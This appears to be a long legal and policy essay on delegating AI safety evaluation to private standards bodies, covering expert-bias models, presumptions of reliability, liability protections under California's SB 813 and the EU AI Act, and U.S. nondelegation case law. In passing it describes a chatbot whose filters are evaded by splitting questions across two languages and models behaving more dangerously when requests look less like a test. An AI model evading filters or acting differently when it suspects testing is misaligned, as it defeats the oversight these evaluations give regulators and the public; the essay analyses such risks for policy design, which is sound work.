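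| What the regulator does | Expected loss, bias of 0.1 | Expected loss, bias of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Acts uninformed | 0.083 | 0.083 |
| Takes advice | 0.031 | 0.083 |
| Delegates without limits | 0.010 | 0.090 |
| Delegates with a limit on leniency | 0.009 | 0.054 |

When the body's bias is small, delegating to it is much better than taking its advice, because the body uses everything it knows and the regulator loses only a small, fixed amount. At a bias of 0.3, the body can't credibly communicate anything, so its advice is worthless, and delegating without limits is slightly worse than guessing. Delegating and guessing break even at a bias of about 0.29.

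The last row of the table matters most for designing a regulator. The economist Bengt Holmström showed in 1977 that the best arrangement in this example is to let the expert choose freely up to a limit of 1 minus the bias. With a bias of 0.3, the body could choose any trigger up to 0.7, which cuts the expected loss to 0.054, well below the loss from guessing. A fairly large bias is therefore not a good enough reason to ignore an expert body. The regulator can set the most lenient result it will allow and let the body decide within that limit.

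Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, finds more generally that a decision-maker does better by delegating to an expert than by taking the expert's advice, as long as their conflict of interest is not too large relative to the decision-maker's uncertainty. He also finds that keeping a veto usually makes the decision-maker worse off unless the conflict is extreme. A plausible reason is that an expert who fears a veto will propose whatever is likely to pass, and so reveal less. This is a reason not to rely only on the power to approve or remand, which is the power FERC has.

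The advantage of delegation over advice depends on having a range of options, though. Sørensen models a yes-or-no decision in *Accept or Reject* and finds that an uninformed decision-maker gets the same outcome from advice as from delegation. A regulator would therefore gain more by delegating the choice of a sample size than by delegating approval of a finished standard.

Ottaviani also considers an expert who can't tell whether the listener will correct for bias or follow the advice literally. If both are equally likely and the bias is 0.1, the expert exaggerates by 0.2. A listener who follows the advice literally then loses 0.04, four times the loss from openly delegating the decision to the expert. A regulator that claims to review every standard but approves many of them unread could likewise end up following exaggerated advice.

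### What the model leaves out

The main problem with applying this model to AI is its assumption that the expert always knows the right answer. In AI evaluation, the standards body may know only a little more than the regulator. If the example is extended to this case, delegating beats guessing only if the body's knowledge would reduce the regulator's expected loss by more than *b*². The body has to know enough to remove at least 12% of the loss from guessing if its bias is 0.1, and 48% if its bias is 0.2. Delegation can therefore still make sense when the science is immature, but the regulator can tolerate much less bias.

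The basic model also assumes that the expert acquires its knowledge without effort. In *Benefiting from Bias*, economists Ball and Gao (2023) analyze an expert that must work to learn the answer. Giving the expert discretion encourages that work, because an expert with no control over the decision gains little from learning more. When the expert's bias is small, the best arrangement limits how far it can go in its favored direction and also bans options near the one it would choose if it had learned nothing.

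A strict default would be a practical equivalent of that ban, which would make a strange regulation if taken literally. The default would apply whenever the standards body hasn't done the research to justify something else, so a body that prefers lenient tests would have to do that research first.

Three other assumptions may make delegation look better than it is. The first is that nobody can check the expert's reports. A real standards body can file data for the regulator to examine, which would make its advice more useful. The second is that the regulator knows the size and direction of the expert's bias, which it would need to know to set the best limit. The third is that an error toward leniency is as harmful as an equal error toward strictness. This is unlikely for a pathogen test, since missing a dangerous model could be much worse than delaying a safe one.

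The example also involves only one decision, whereas a real body makes many. It may restrain its bias to protect its reputation, or behave well until the regulator stops checking. The numbers illustrate how bias and expertise trade off, but a legislator can't use them to determine how biased an actual organization is.

### Which AI questions deserve deference

A regulator can decide separately, for each question a standard covers, how much to defer to the standards body. It can consider how much more the body knows about the question than the regulator does, and how far the body's interests differ from the public's.

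The case for deference is strongest for measurement technique, such as how to recruit novices, train graders or correct for repeated comparisons. Specialists know far more about this than most officials, and many of these choices don't favor either strictness or leniency. Some do, such as the size of a trial, because larger trials cost developers more. The regulator should therefore decide the smallest danger the test must be able to detect, and give due weight to the body's view of how to detect it.

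Threat scenarios call for a mixture of deference and independent judgment. Biologists are better than most officials at judging which steps in making a pathogen would stop a novice. Intelligence agencies may know more about who is trying and what equipment they have. A body that depends on developers might also leave out the scenarios in which their models perform most dangerously, and a reviewer is less likely to notice a missing scenario than a badly written one. The regulator should give due weight to the body's view that a listed scenario is realistic, but it should decide for itself whether the list is complete and be able to add scenarios.

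Acceptable risk is mostly a question of values. Experts can estimate how often a model with a given score would help someone complete an attack, and the regulator should give weight to that estimate. But expertise can't settle how much risk the public should bear in exchange for a useful product. The regulator should decide that without deferring to the standards body, and publish its reasons. The standards body can help by showing how many dangers would be missed at several thresholds, and what delays and costs each would cause.

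Dividing control this way can create problems. *Strategic control and strategic communication* (Alonso, 2009) finds that sharing control with an expert can help when two decisions are complementary, meaning that each makes the other more valuable, but not when one can substitute for the other. Tests and thresholds are probably partly complementary and partly substitutes. A precise test makes a strict threshold more useful, but a body that dislikes the threshold could undermine it by choosing an insensitive test. This is another reason for the regulator to set the threshold and the test's minimum sensitivity together.

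The regulator should not defer to the standards body on how a standard affects competitors. FERC can't defer to NERC on competition, and the OCC case shows why that rule makes sense, since the exchanges that would receive the dividends also had seats on the board that approved them. An AI regulator should ask whether a small developer could afford the test, whether the standard requires a product that only one company sells, and whether the companies that drafted the standard already comply with it. It could ask a competition agency to help answer these questions.

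Open-weight developers need particular attention. They publish their models' weights, the numbers a model learns during training, so that others can run and modify the models on their own computers. A body dominated by companies that keep their weights private might require developers to monitor every user for signs of an attack, which an open-weight developer couldn't do once people had downloaded the model. The rule might be a reasonable response to a serious danger, or mainly a way to exclude a rival.

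Treating both kinds of developer the same way wouldn't always be fair either. Users can remove the filters from a downloaded model, so testing an open-weight model only with its filters on would understate its risk. The regulator should give due weight to technical evidence on how easily users can remove safeguards. It should then decide for itself whether the proposed rule is necessary, or whether an open-weight developer could meet the same safety goal another way, such as by removing dangerous material from the training data.

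### A presumption in an immature field

The best argument for presuming that a standard is sound is that somebody has to choose a test before the science is settled, and the regulator may know even less than the standards body. A presumption also gives developers more certainty. Without one, a developer that failed a test could dispute every choice behind it, from the novices' education to the wording of the scoring guide. A standards body that expects its work to count also has more reason to invest in research, as Ball and Gao's model suggests.

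The argument against a presumption is that regulators should presume only what is usually true. NERC had decades of voluntary standards behind it by 2007, but a new AI standards body would have no such record. Moot thinks FERC's deference shouldn't depend in the long run on whether it considers NERC a strong organization, but he acknowledges that this was a factor in the early years. AI regulation would also be in its early years for some time.

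A rebuttable presumption may also be so hard to rebut that it amounts to nearly conclusive acceptance. The test questions have to stay secret, and most frontier developers control access to their models, so an outside scientist who suspects that a test is bad may have no way to prove it.

On balance, regulators should at first give a new standards body's work due weight, then grant a presumption of reliability to one method at a time. To qualify, a method would have to separate models with a known dangerous capability from models without it, produce similar results when two independent evaluators use it, and pass an outside check of its questions and scoring. The presumption should cover only the method's reliability, not the acceptable level of risk or the effect on competition, and it should end when the standard expires.

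The law could also make the presumption easier to rebut in one direction. Someone who argues that a test is too lax would only need to raise a real doubt, while a developer that argues it is too strict would have to prove it. This makes sense if missing a dangerous model is worse than delaying a safe one. But a developer could exploit the lower standard to challenge any test a rival had passed, so the regulator should require actual results and not just an expert's opinion.

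Any of the following should be enough to rebut the presumption:

1. A model that the regulator knows to be dangerous passes the test.
2. A second competent evaluator follows the same standard and gets a result that differs by more than chance would explain.
3. An audit finds enough errors in the questions or scoring to turn a fail into a pass.
4. A model behaves much more dangerously when the same requests look less like a test.
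5. Someone uses a model that passed to cause the kind of harm the test was supposed to rule out, by a method the test claimed to cover.
6. The body hid a conflict of interest or departed from its own procedures in a way that could have affected the result.

A regulator shouldn't overrule a certified body just because a better test exists, since there will usually be one in a field that moves this fast. Disagreement among experts shouldn't be enough either, nor should a respected developer failing the body's test.

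Rebutting the presumption wouldn't automatically cancel the standard, but the body would have to prove by a deadline that its method works. Until then, the regulator would treat the test like an expired one: results would be published, but a pass wouldn't count.

This will work only if some outsiders can look for the evidence, so the law should give qualified laboratories confidential access to the test questions and to at least some of the models that passed. If developers or the standards body refuse that access, the presumption should lapse.

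## What a developer gains by meeting an approved standard

Suppose a chatbot passes the filter test with one harmful answer in 5,000 attempts. Two months later, someone uses it to help make a toxin that injures 40 people. He gets past the filters by splitting his questions between two languages, a method missing from the test's pool of attacks. A researcher had warned the developer about this method three weeks earlier, but the developer had put off the fix. The injured people sue. How much passing the test helps the developer depends on the legal effect lawmakers have given to a pass.

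### From no effect to full protection

The law can also give no weight to the fact that a developer met an approved standard. Pennsylvania courts, for example, have long excluded evidence that a product met industry standards from strict liability cases, which depend on whether the product was defective and not on how careful its maker was. Under such a rule, the jury would not hear about the filter test.

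More often, American courts admit compliance as evidence and let the jury decide how much it counts. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugboats lost their barges in a storm because they had no working radios to receive the weather forecast. Most tug owners did not yet supply radios, but the court held the owner liable anyway, because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution. An AI standard that developers largely wrote themselves could also leave out sensible precautions that the industry has been slow to adopt.

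A rebuttable presumption of reasonable care may add very little, even though it sounds stronger. People who sue for negligence already have to prove that the defendant was careless. If the presumption disappears once they offer some evidence of carelessness, the researcher's warning would be enough to remove it, and the case would continue as before.

A presumption matters only if it makes injured people prove something extra. Texas law presumes that a manufacturer isn't liable if its product met mandatory federal safety standards. To overcome that presumption, the injured person must show that the standards were inadequate to protect the public, or that the manufacturer withheld or misrepresented information relevant to judging the standards.

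Under the European Union's presumption of conformity, authorities presume that a product that meets a recognized standard also meets the legal requirements the standard covers. The presumption mainly affects the developer's dealings with regulators, and it doesn't decide a lawsuit by someone the product injured.

A full safe harbor ends a lawsuit once the developer shows it met the conditions. In 1995 Michigan gave drug makers nearly this much protection for drugs approved by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), except when the maker had bribed or deceived the agency. The state repealed the law in 2023.

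| Effect of the pass | What the developer must show | What the other side must show | Likely result in the chatbot case |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing, since the pass doesn't count | The injured people must prove carelessness or a defect. | The ignored warning gives them a good negligence case. |
| Admissible evidence | That it passed | The injured people must prove carelessness. | The jury weighs the pass against the warning. |
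| Weak presumption of care | That it passed | The injured people must offer some evidence of carelessness, then prove it as usual. | The warning removes the presumption, and the jury decides as above. |
| Strong presumption, as in Texas | That it passed | The injured people must prove that the test was inadequate or that the developer hid relevant information. | They need experts who can attack the test, and could easily lose. |
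| Presumption of conformity | That it met the recognized standard | A regulator must show that the chatbot breaks the law anyway. | The regulator has a harder case, but the lawsuit goes ahead under other rules. |
| Full safe harbor | That it passed and met any other conditions | The injured people must prove that an exception applies, such as intentional misconduct. | They lose, because putting off a fix isn't intentional harm. |

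The injured people would also have to prove that the chatbot's help contributed to the attack, except under the safe harbor, where the case ends early. This could be harder than proving carelessness, because the attacker might have found the same information with an internet search.

### How California's protection shrank

California's SB 813 began as nearly a full safe harbor and ended as a rule about evidence. Under the March 2025 version, a company could defeat a claim for injury or property damage by showing that a state-designated private body had certified the AI system at the time of the injury. The only exception was intentional misconduct. Sen. McNerney's office said developers that joined the voluntary scheme would receive "certain legal protections."

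The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) reports that the non-profit Fathom sponsored the bill and hoped to become one of the certifying bodies. The bill's findings, which CalMatters reproduces, included the claim that a lower risk of lawsuits encourages investment and innovation. The Reason Foundation's *California’s Senate Bill 813 is a novel approach to AI safety* warned lawmakers against deciding too early who certifies that companies are making a good-faith effort.

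The Judiciary Committee's staff objected that the defense protected not only the developer of a certified system but also companies that merely used it. In their example, a company notices serious safety problems in certified self-driving software but puts the cars on the road anyway, and one kills a pedestrian. The pedestrian's family could sue neither the company nor the developer. The staff added that companies would have a reason not to look for dangers, because anything they found might be used as evidence of intent.

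Consumer and child advocacy groups also wanted the defense removed. They gave the example of an armed drone that accidentally shoots down an airliner. The drone's developer would keep the defense even if the Attorney General was already trying to remove the certifying body's designation.

Consumer Attorneys of California, the trial lawyers' association, argued that a developer can already tell a court that it followed a good standard, so a special defense matters most when the standard is bad. I think no supporter of the defense fully answered this argument.

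In April 2025, McNerney agreed to replace the defense with a rebuttable presumption that the developer had exercised reasonable care. The presumption applied only to developers, so companies using their systems lost the protection. The committee then approved the bill 10 to 0. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) gives the new wording, under which an injured person could overcome the presumption with admissible evidence that the court found contrary to it. On a natural reading, this was the weak kind of presumption, and the researcher's warning would probably have overcome it.

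Both 2025 versions also had a timing problem, because the protection depended on whether the system was certified when the injury happened. If the chatbot helped the attacker in March and people were hurt in September, a certificate first issued in June would protect the developer, but one held in March and lost in June would not. A better rule would use the date of the conduct that the lawsuit is about.

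In October 2025, Fathom's co-founder Andrew Freedman said that the bill's next version would change the type of legal protection after input from various groups, according to Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025). The amendments of January 5, 2026 then seem to have removed the presumption. A Senate floor analysis from that month doesn't list it among the bill's provisions, although an older cost estimate in the same document still mentions it. The analysis gives no reason for the change. The trial lawyers and child advocates still opposed the bill, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation had joined them.

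TechNet, a technology trade group, complained that the bill "lacks clear incentives". But it had also opposed the 2025 bill, which offered a very large incentive, so its complaint is weak evidence that legal protection would have gained the industry's support.

A version of the clause close to the final wording first appeared in amendments described in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026), prepared for a July 1 hearing. Committee staff attributed this and other changes to "further stakeholder feedback" without naming anyone. The California Chamber of Commerce had asked whether the state's standards would be advisory or would become benchmarks in practice. The clause partly answers that question, but this doesn't show that the Chamber asked for it.

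Under section 8898.4(b) of the enacted law, the fact that someone performed an audit following a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm from AI. The clause mentions performing an audit but not passing one, so it could help either side. For example, if the auditor had warned about attacks that switch languages, the injured people would want the jury to see the report.

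The July draft referred to standards "published" under the law, because a new state commission would have written them. The enacted text in GovBuddy creates no commission and refers instead to standards "identified" under the law. The agency must identify existing standards when it writes its criteria for evaluators, but courts may have to decide whether the clause therefore covers a particular pathogen test.

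The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to Sen. McNerney's office. It gives developers little new, since courts would probably consider a good audit anyway, as the trial lawyers argued. The remaining reasons to get an audit are mostly commercial, such as reassuring customers and government buyers.

### Europe's route to a presumption

The European Union gives compliance more weight, but only after a public authority has checked the standard. The AI Act and the EU's 2012 regulation on standardization set out the route:

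1. **Request.** The European Commission asks the standards organizations CEN and CENELEC to write standards for particular legal requirements by a deadline. They can refuse. The Commission made its AI request in May 2023, before the AI Act had passed, and covered ten subjects, including risk management, data quality, human oversight and cybersecurity.
2. **Drafting.** A joint committee of the two organizations, JTC 21, writes the drafts. Its experts come from companies, universities and civil society, and national standards bodies comment and vote.
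3. **Assessment.** The Commission, working with the two organizations, checks whether the text does what the request asked.
4. **Publication.** If the Commission is satisfied, it publishes a reference to the standard in the Official Journal, the EU's legal gazette. Until then, a developer can follow the standard but gets no presumption from it.
5. **Presumption.** Under Article 40 of the AI Act, authorities presume that a system meeting the standard also meets the legal requirements the standard covers. A developer can ignore the standard, but must then show in some other way that it complies.
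6. **Formal objection.** A member state or the European Parliament can object that a standard doesn't fully satisfy the law. The Commission can then restrict or withdraw the reference, which limits or ends the presumption.
7. **Common specifications.** If the organizations refuse the request, miss the deadline or deliver an inadequate standard, Article 41 lets the Commission write the rules itself, as long as it doesn't expect to publish a suitable standard within a reasonable time. Meeting these rules earns the same presumption. The Commission must repeal them once it publishes a standard that covers the same requirements.

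The last step lets the Commission write a replacement standard itself, while FERC can only order NERC to try again. But a regulator that asked outsiders to write the original because it lacked the expertise may struggle to write a good replacement.

A company that makes certain biometric systems can assess them itself if it has fully applied the recognized standards or common specifications. Otherwise it must use a notified body, which is an outside evaluator. A weak standard could therefore make a bad system look compliant and also let the company avoid the evaluator who might have noticed the problem.

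Under Article 82 of the EU AI Act, a national authority can require a company to fix or withdraw a high-risk system that complies with the Act but is still dangerous. Any AI law that presumes a system is compliant if it meets an approved standard should include a similar power. Otherwise, a regulator might have to prove that the standard is defective before it could act on an obvious danger.

The presumption doesn't protect a developer from claims by people its product injures. The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers software, including AI, placed on the market after December 9, 2026. Meeting a recognized standard isn't a complete defense under the directive, but if a product breaks a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred, the court presumes that the product was defective. Under California's law, however, failing to meet a standard doesn't create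 liability by itself.

CEN and CENELEC missed their original April 2025 deadline for the AI standards. In October 2025, they opened the first major draft, on quality management, to public comment and adopted emergency measures to finish the main standards by the end of 2026. None of the main standards seems to have completed the full approval process by late 2026.

The EU has responded largely by moving the main high-risk duties from August 2026 to December 2027. This spares developers from complying without a standard to follow, but a private committee's delay has thereby postponed legal protections for the public.

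### Codes of practice for general-purpose models

The EU relies on a code of practice for general-purpose models, which the Commission's 2023 request didn't cover. Independent experts drafted the code with comments from developers, academics and civil society, and published it in July 2025. The Commission and the member states' AI Board endorsed it as adequate the following month.

Until a recognized standard is available, a developer can use the code to show that it meets its duties under the Act. This is weaker than a presumption of conformity, which a developer can earn only by meeting recognized standards or common specifications. The Commission must also consider commitments under the code when it sets a fine. A developer that doesn't sign the code must show that it complies by other adequate means.

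Even this modest benefit attracted most of the leading Western developers. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed the code in 2025, while xAI signed only its safety and security chapter and Meta refused to sign. The companies would have had legal duties whether or not they signed, and the code offered them an easier way to comply, which California's voluntary audits don't.

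### What stronger protection buys, and what it costs

The case for giving developers legal protection is strongest when a scheme is voluntary. A developer that invites an evaluator in spends money, reveals secrets and may create a document that could be used against it in a lawsuit. It may stay out if it gets nothing in return, and even a demanding standard does little good if no developer uses it. Dean Ball's framework offers protection for this reason, but only from lawsuits over customers' misuse.

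The argument for a safe harbor is much weaker when the law already requires the test. Large developers in Illinois will have to undergo annual audits from 2028 whether or not an audit protects them in court, so a safe harbor would reward them for something they had to do anyway.

Protection from liability can also discourage precautions that the standard doesn't require. Suppose an attack would cause $500 million in damages and has a 1% chance of happening each year. A better filter would cut the chance to 0.5% and cost $2 million a year. If the developer expected to pay all the damages, the filter would save it an average of $2.5 million a year, more than the filter costs. If certification would defeat half of the claims, the filter would save the developer only $1.25 million a year, and buying it would lose money.

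The standard could require the better filter only if the standards body had thought of it, and in the chatbot case the body hadn't thought of attacks that switch languages. The developer knew about the problem first, so it was the party that most needed a reason to act.

The threat of a lawsuit is an imperfect way to make developers careful. A mass-casualty attack could cause more damage than a developer can pay for, so the threat is weaker than it should be. Trials are also slow, and juries may judge technical evidence badly. These are good reasons to have a standard as well as liability, but they don't show that meeting the standard should remove liability.

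A weak standard also does more harm as the protection gets stronger. If passing the test counts only as evidence, a court can find that the test was poor and hold the developer liable, which warns other developers not to rely on it. Under a full safe harbor, the same test would protect every developer that passed. Judges would dismiss cases before the injured people could obtain internal documents, so the public might not learn why the test missed the problem.

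### Why heavy deference and strong protection don't mix

A strong presumption in favor of developers who meet a standard makes sense only if somebody has checked the standard. If the regulator approves a 60-person biology trial only because the standards body explained its choice rationally, the regulator has found that the choice was defensible, but not that the trial is good enough to protect the public. A court that presumed a developer was careful because its model passed would then be relying on a judgment the regulator never made.

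Under American law, makers of medical devices have gained strong protection from patients' lawsuits only after a close FDA review. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the Supreme Court let a patient sue over a pacemaker that the FDA had cleared as substantially equivalent to older devices, a kind of review that took an average of about 20 hours. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Court blocked a patient's claims over a catheter that had gone through the FDA's full approval process, which took an average of 1,200 hours. In both cases the Court was interpreting a statute, not announcing a general principle.

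Strong protection would also make the standards body less trustworthy. If passing the test defeats lawsuits, developers gain more from an easy test and have more reason to press the body for one. In the economists' model of a biased expert, this pressure would increase the body's bias, so the regulator should defer to it less. A legislature that strengthens the protection therefore can't assume that the regulator's existing level of deference is still safe.

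A strong presumption would require injured people to show what was wrong with the test, but they usually couldn't see the secret test questions or run experiments on the model. A law that creates such a presumption should at least let their experts examine the questions, the test records and the model under a court's confidentiality order.

Courts could reasonably start by treating a pass as admissible evidence when the regulator has given the standards body due weight. Once the regulator has independently checked a method, as it would before presuming the method reliable, a court could presume that the test result was accurate. The presumption should cover only the version and the danger tested, not whether the developer was careful in everything else, so the people injured in the chatbot case could still win by proving that the developer ignored the warning.

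A narrow safe harbor would be a useful reward for developers that report dangers. If a developer promptly tells the regulator about a failed test or a new way around its filters, and fixes the problem by a deadline, the law could protect it from fines for the failure it reported. People harmed by the model could still sue.

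## Legal limits on giving power to private bodies

A standard that developers must obey is a kind of law, and the United States Constitution limits who can make law. If Congress let a private standards body write a pathogen test, fine developers whose models failed it and bar those models from the market, one of them would probably ask a court to strike down the whole arrangement. The court would look first at cases from the 1930s about coal and from the 2020s about horse racing.

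### The coal cases

Under the private nondelegation doctrine, Congress can let a private body help a government agency but not govern on its own. The doctrine developed in two court cases about coal.

In 1935 Congress passed a law that let large coal producers bind small ones. If the producers of more than two-thirds of the country's coal agreed on maximum working hours with the unions of more than half the miners, every other producer had to follow the agreement. All producers paid a 15% tax on their sales, but those that joined the scheme got back 90% of it. The Supreme Court struck the law down in *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936). It called giving producers this power "legislative delegation in its most obnoxious form", partly because they competed with the companies they would regulate.

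Congress tried again in 1937. Boards of coal producers, with as much expertise and self-interest as before, still proposed minimum prices, but a federal commission could now approve, reject or change them. The Court upheld this version in *Sunshine Anthracite Coal v. Adkins* (1940) because the producers were subordinate to the commission and the commission set the prices.

Courts still ask whether the private body is subordinate to an agency. A law that bound every AI developer to whatever test most frontier laboratories agreed on would fail, as the first coal law did, because the laboratories would not be subordinate to an agency.

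Making a standards body part of the government may not solve the legal problem if the body competes with the companies it regulates. In 2016, the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that Congress couldn't give Amtrak, the national passenger railroad, regulatory power over the freight railroads that compete with it for track, even though Amtrak legally counts as part of the government. In 2018, the court let the scheme continue without the arbitrator, who could have imposed Amtrak's preferred standards over a federal agency's objection.

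### The last word on a standard

In 2022 the Fifth Circuit, the appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, ruled that the horse-racing law failed the coal test. It concluded that the private racing authority had the last word on policy, because the FTC couldn't reject a rule merely for being unwise. After Congress gave the FTC the power to change the authority's rules, the Fifth, Sixth and Eighth Circuits all accepted the rulemaking part of the law, according to FBT Gibbons' *Off to the Races* (2026).

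An AI law could copy the features that satisfied those courts. No standard should bind anyone until the regulator approves it, and the regulator should be able to refuse or change a standard because it is bad policy. Thomas notes that some courts have suggested the regulator must have the power to change standards.

FERC can't edit a grid standard, so a strict reading of the 2022 decision would cast doubt on the grid statute too. That statute is probably safe, because FERC must decide for itself whether a standard is just, reasonable and in the public interest. The FTC did not have to make a comparable judgment about racing rules. Still, copying the grid statute for AI would carry a legal risk, which Congress could avoid by letting the regulator edit standards.

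Frequent revisions create another risk. If a law required developers to pass "the latest version" of a private biology test, the standards body would change developers' legal duties every time it revised the test. Federal agencies avoid this problem when they refer to a private standard in a regulation, because only the edition they approved becomes binding. Later editions need a new approval. An AI regulator could approve a large pool of questions and a method of drawing from it, so that the standards body could use fresh questions without changing the standard.

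The Supreme Court gave drafters somewhat more freedom to rely on private bodies in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025). Every quarter, a private company estimates how much the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) will need to subsidize phone and internet service. The FCC uses the estimate to set a charge on telecommunications companies. Under the FCC's rules, the figures count as approved if it does nothing for 14 days. The Fifth Circuit had objected to this arrangement, but the Supreme Court upheld it because the FCC kept final "decision-making authority", in the words of a Sixth Circuit ruling that applied the decision to horse racing.

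Automatic approval may therefore be constitutional in some settings. But estimating a budget involves much less policy than deciding how dangerous a model is allowed to be, so a court might not extend the ruling to AI standards. Presuming that a standard is sound is probably safer legally, provided the regulator can reject the standard on the evidence and keeps control of policy questions such as acceptable risk. If the regulator had to treat the standard as conclusive, it would have almost nothing to decide, which is the problem that led a court to hold the original racing law unconstitutional.

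### Penalties and expulsion

Courts disagree about how closely an agency must supervise enforcement. The racing authority can investigate people, issue subpoenas, conduct searches, impose fines and ask courts for injunctions. Someone it punishes can get a fresh hearing before an administrative law judge, then ask the FTC for review, which the FTC may decline, and then go to federal court. FBT Gibbons notes that suspensions and fines stay in effect during this process.

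The Sixth Circuit upheld the arrangement in 2023, reasoning that the FTC could use its power over the rules to control enforcement, for example by requiring the authority to get FTC approval before imposing penalties. The Fifth Circuit disagreed in July 2024, holding that the FTC couldn't use a rule to rewrite a statute that gives enforcement to the authority, and that reviewing a penalty afterward came too late. The Eighth Circuit sided with the Sixth two months later.

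On June 30, 2025, the Supreme Court told all three courts to reconsider in light of its FCC decision. The Sixth Circuit upheld the law again that December. Its chief judge, Jeffrey Sutton, wrote that the authority "lacks the final say over rulemaking and enforcement", as quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Sixth Circuit Again Finds Horseracing Safety Law Constitutional* (2025). The Fifth Circuit (2026) reissued its earlier ruling on June 11, with a new section explaining that the FCC case made no difference because the FCC's private administrator only gives advice, whereas the racing authority prosecutes people.

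The Fifth Circuit also rejected a comparison with FINRA. The SEC can enforce FINRA's rules itself, cancel its registration and remove its directors, and the court found that the FTC has none of these powers over the racing authority. The court put its ruling on hold while the parties went back to the Supreme Court.

The FTC asked the Supreme Court in August to hear the case. The following month, Supreme Court Report, a site that tracks the Court's docket, estimated a 62% chance that the Court would agree, compared with about 4% for an ordinary petition of this kind. States that lost in the Sixth Circuit have filed their own petition. An AI bill written before the Court settles the dispute should satisfy the stricter Fifth Circuit. It could do so by requiring the private body to get the regulator's approval before it searches a developer's offices, sues the developer or puts a serious penalty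 into effect.

A securities case supports the same caution. FINRA began a fast-track proceeding to expel Alpine Securities, a brokerage it accused of disobeying an earlier order. The expulsion would have taken effect immediately. Since most brokerages can't do business with the public unless they belong to FINRA, Alpine could have collapsed before the SEC heard its appeal.

In *Alpine Securities v. FINRA* (2024), the D.C. Circuit let FINRA's proceeding continue but barred it from expelling Alpine until the SEC had reviewed the expulsion or Alpine had let the appeal deadline pass. As Frazier points out, this was a preliminary ruling about what Alpine was likely to prove. The court didn't hold that every FINRA penalty must wait for SEC review.

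An AI body that revoked a certificate a developer needed to release its models would have much the same power over that developer. A private evaluator would too if its refusal kept a model off the market, even if its legal role were only to test models. The regulator should therefore review such decisions before they take effect. Frazier suggests fixed deadlines for that review, and a rule on whether the model can stay in use with temporary safeguards during an appeal. The regulator also needs its own emergency power to suspend a model, because an AI-assisted attack could happen while a private body waits for the regulator's review.

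Fines raise a further problem, because a penalty can be unlawful even if an agency approves it. The FTC upheld a horse trainer's two-year suspension but canceled a $25,000 fine because the administrative law judge had no authority to impose it (Minsky, 2026, *FTC Upholds Horse Trainer's Ban, Scraps $25K Penalty*). In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court held that people have a right to a jury trial when the SEC seeks to fine them for securities fraud. The Fifth Circuit ruled in March 2026 that the FTC can't decide deceptive-advertising claims through its own internal process, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Intuit Inc. v. FTC*.

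A developer accused of lying about its test results could make a similar argument. One accused of skipping a required test would have a weaker case, because in 1977 the Court allowed an agency to fine employers for workplace safety violations without a jury, and *Jarkesy* didn't overrule that decision. Congress could avoid most of this uncertainty by requiring the regulator to seek large fines in federal court.

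### The regulator's position in court

After the regulator approves a standard, developers or victims' groups may sue over it. Judges generally accepted an agency's reasonable interpretation of an unclear statute until the Supreme Court ended that practice in *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024). Judges now decide for themselves what a statute means.

For example, an AI law might tell the regulator to approve tests for "catastrophic misuse". If the regulator approved a test for models that attack computer systems without anyone telling them to, a developer could argue that nobody had misused the model. A judge would decide whether "misuse" covers this case, and would give weight to the regulator's expert view only as far as the judge found it persuasive.

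Under *Loper Bright*, Congress can still give an agency discretion, including through words such as "appropriate" or "reasonable". Judges then check whether the agency stayed within the limits of that discretion and reasoned properly. They also still give agencies considerable leeway on technical facts, such as whether a biology trial needs 200 participants or 500, as long as the agency can cite supporting evidence. An AI law should therefore list the dangers it covers and state that the regulator decides which tests are adequate for each.

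A private body's own decisions can face similar scrutiny. In April 2026 a federal court in Kentucky rejected the racing authority's method of charging fees based on prize money. FBT Gibbons reports that the court found the method "arbitrary and capricious" under the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how federal agencies make decisions. An AI standards body should expect to explain its fees as carefully as its tests.

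### The president's control over the regulator

In *Trump v. Slaughter*, decided on June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court held 6 to 3 that Congress can't stop the president from firing members of the FTC without cause. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) explains that the decision overruled a 1935 precedent. The ruling lets the president remove the heads of most independent agencies at will, although the Court treated the Federal Reserve differently in another case that day, according to DLA Piper's *Supreme Court overrules Humphrey’s Executor, upholds Federal Reserve independence* (2026). The leaders of an AI regulator would almost certainly have no more protection than FTC commissioners.

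The private nondelegation doctrine makes it harder to keep a standards body independent, because it requires the regulator to control the body. Thomas would let only the board of his proposed SRO remove its members, partly to protect the SRO from politics. But the Fifth Circuit treated the SEC's power to remove FINRA's directors as evidence that FINRA is subordinate to the SEC. Limiting removal to the board could therefore weaken the SRO's defense in court, though the other powers Thomas gives its supervisor, including the power to enforce the rules directly, would help offset that weakness.

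Another legal challenge could determine who chooses the board. Under the Constitution's Appointments Clause, only the president, a court or the head of a department can appoint "officers of the United States" (and the Senate must confirm the most senior). The Cato Institute's *Private Entities That Wield Public Power Aren't Exempt from the Appointments Clause* argues that the racing authority's directors are officers because they hold continuing positions and issue binding federal rules. The Fifth Circuit rejected this claim because the authority is private. Racing businesses in Texas have asked the Supreme Court to reverse that part of the decision.

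If they won, developers probably couldn't elect the directors of an AI body that wrote binding rules. If the body's supervisor were part of the Commerce Department, the Commerce Secretary might have to appoint them, which would give the president still more influence. Congress could at least require the regulator to take public comment and give evidence-based reasons before it changed a standard. A court could then check those reasons, no matter who ordered the change.

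### Safe and contested designs

These decisions leave some designs on much firmer legal ground than others.

| Design for an AI law | Legal position at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|
| A private body publishes tests that developers are free to ignore. | Safe from a private nondelegation challenge |
| The regulator approves each standard on its merits and can edit it. | Safe under the rulings of all three appeals courts in the racing cases |
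| The regulator can approve a standard or send it back, but can't edit it. | Probably safe if the regulator makes its own policy judgment |
| A standard becomes binding if the regulator misses its deadline. | Uncertain for rules that involve major policy choices |
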